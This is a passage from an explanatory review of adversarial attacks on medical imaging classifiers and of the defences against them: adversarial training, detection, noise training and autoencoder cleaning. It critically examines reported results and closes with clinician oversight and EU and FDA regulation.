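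They also tested whether simpler networks are more robust without adversarial training, as Ma and colleagues' explanation would predict. Under PGD at ε = 1, a five-layer network kept 88.4% accuracy on chest X-rays, compared with 15.1% for a ResNet-8 and 0.8% for a ResNet-50. The five-layer network is shallow, but its 7 by 7 filters, which start at 32 and double in number at each layer, contain about 8.5 million weights. It also lacks the skip connections that carry values past some layers in a ResNet. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of network affects robustness, but not that fewer weights make a network safer.

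The 2023 comparison tested adversarial training alongside detection. Its test sets combined clean images with images attacked by the basic iterative method at ε = 0.004.

| Images | No defence | ResNet detector | Adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung CT | 50.6% | 75.6% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Mammogram | 50.2% | 76.4% | 66.6% | 70.4% |
| Brain MRI | 50.0% | 74.1% | 87.9% | 80.0% |

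The detection figures exclude images correctly flagged as attacked, and those patients would still need a diagnosis. An adversarially trained model has to classify every image, which is harder.

The 50% baseline is also suspicious. In a separate PGD test, accuracy fell from 75.4% to 25.6% on CT, from 76.4% to 23.9% on mammograms and from 92.4% to 7.65% on MRI. Each pair adds up to about 100%, as would happen if the attack reversed nearly every prediction in a two-class task, correcting the wrong ones. The attack probably pushed images away from the classifier's own prediction instead of the correct label.

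### Training on noise and cleaning the image

Adding random noise to the training images takes less computation than adversarial training. Li and Liu (2023), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Breast Cancer Deep Learning Systems*, added noise to breast tissue images and tested the defence only against the fast gradient sign method. The attack lowered accuracy on cancer images from 98.9% to 11.0% without the defence and from 96.7% to 27.5% with it. These percentages fit a test set of 91 cancer images, of which the defended network classified 25 correctly under attack. Goodfellow and colleagues had already found that training with noise gave little protection on handwritten digits.

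Another approach is to clean each image before it reaches the classifier. Ashraf and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that encodes an image and then reconstructs it, hoping that the reconstruction would omit the perturbation. They tested three classifiers on children's chest X-rays labelled normal, bacterial pneumonia or viral pneumonia. They attacked the images with the fast gradient sign method and PGD, using ε from 0.001 to 0.4.

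| Images | Accuracy across the three classifiers |
|---|---|
| Clean | 83% to 86% |
| Attacked | 28% to 38% |
| Attacked, then cleaned by the autoencoder | 31% to 49% |

Each attack setting used 100 test images per class, so guessing would give about 33% accuracy. Even with the defence, the classifiers did only slightly better than guessing, and in one case the autoencoder lowered accuracy by four percentage points.

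The results also contain signs of an error. Accuracy under attack hardly changed as ε grew 400-fold, from a quarter of a grey level to 40% of the range from black to white. For clean images, one table lists VGG19's accuracy as 84% and another lists its weighted recall as 0.38, although the two measures are mathematically the same. Mismatched images and labels could produce such near-random results at every ε. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the attacks or the defence.

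The autoencoder's design may also be a problem. Ashraf and colleagues trained it only to reproduce clean images. It encodes each image as 56 × 56 × 32 = 100,352 numbers, twice as many as the original's 50,176 pixel values, so it doesn't have to discard small details. They also don't report an attack computed through the autoencoder and classifier together, which would be the natural test against an attacker who knows about the defence.

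*Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) raises the more general problem that detectors and denoisers offer no guarantee when they fail to detect or remove a perturbation.

### Clinicians and regulators

People are unlikely to notice a change of one grey level, but there is little evidence on where the limit lies. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues' visibility thresholds of 0.19 and 0.13 came from a single doctor who judged three tissue tiles at 50 attack strengths. In an experiment cited in the 2023 comparison, detectors greatly outperformed human specialists at spotting perturbations in X-rays and fundus photographs.

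A radiologist who doesn't notice the perturbation in an X-ray can still prevent a wrong diagnosis by reading the image independently and seeing the pneumonia that the software missed. This protection is weaker if the radiologist relies on the software's answer, and disappears if the software decides which images a person will read. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues add that pathologists can't directly check some predictions, such as how a patient will respond to treatment. The 2023 comparison concludes that clinicians should closely supervise diagnostic software because neither detection nor adversarial training fully protects it.

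Regulators have begun to name these attacks. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, to have measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices lists deliberately altered inputs among the cybersecurity threats to consider. Neither document sets a perturbation size to test or a minimum robust accuracy.
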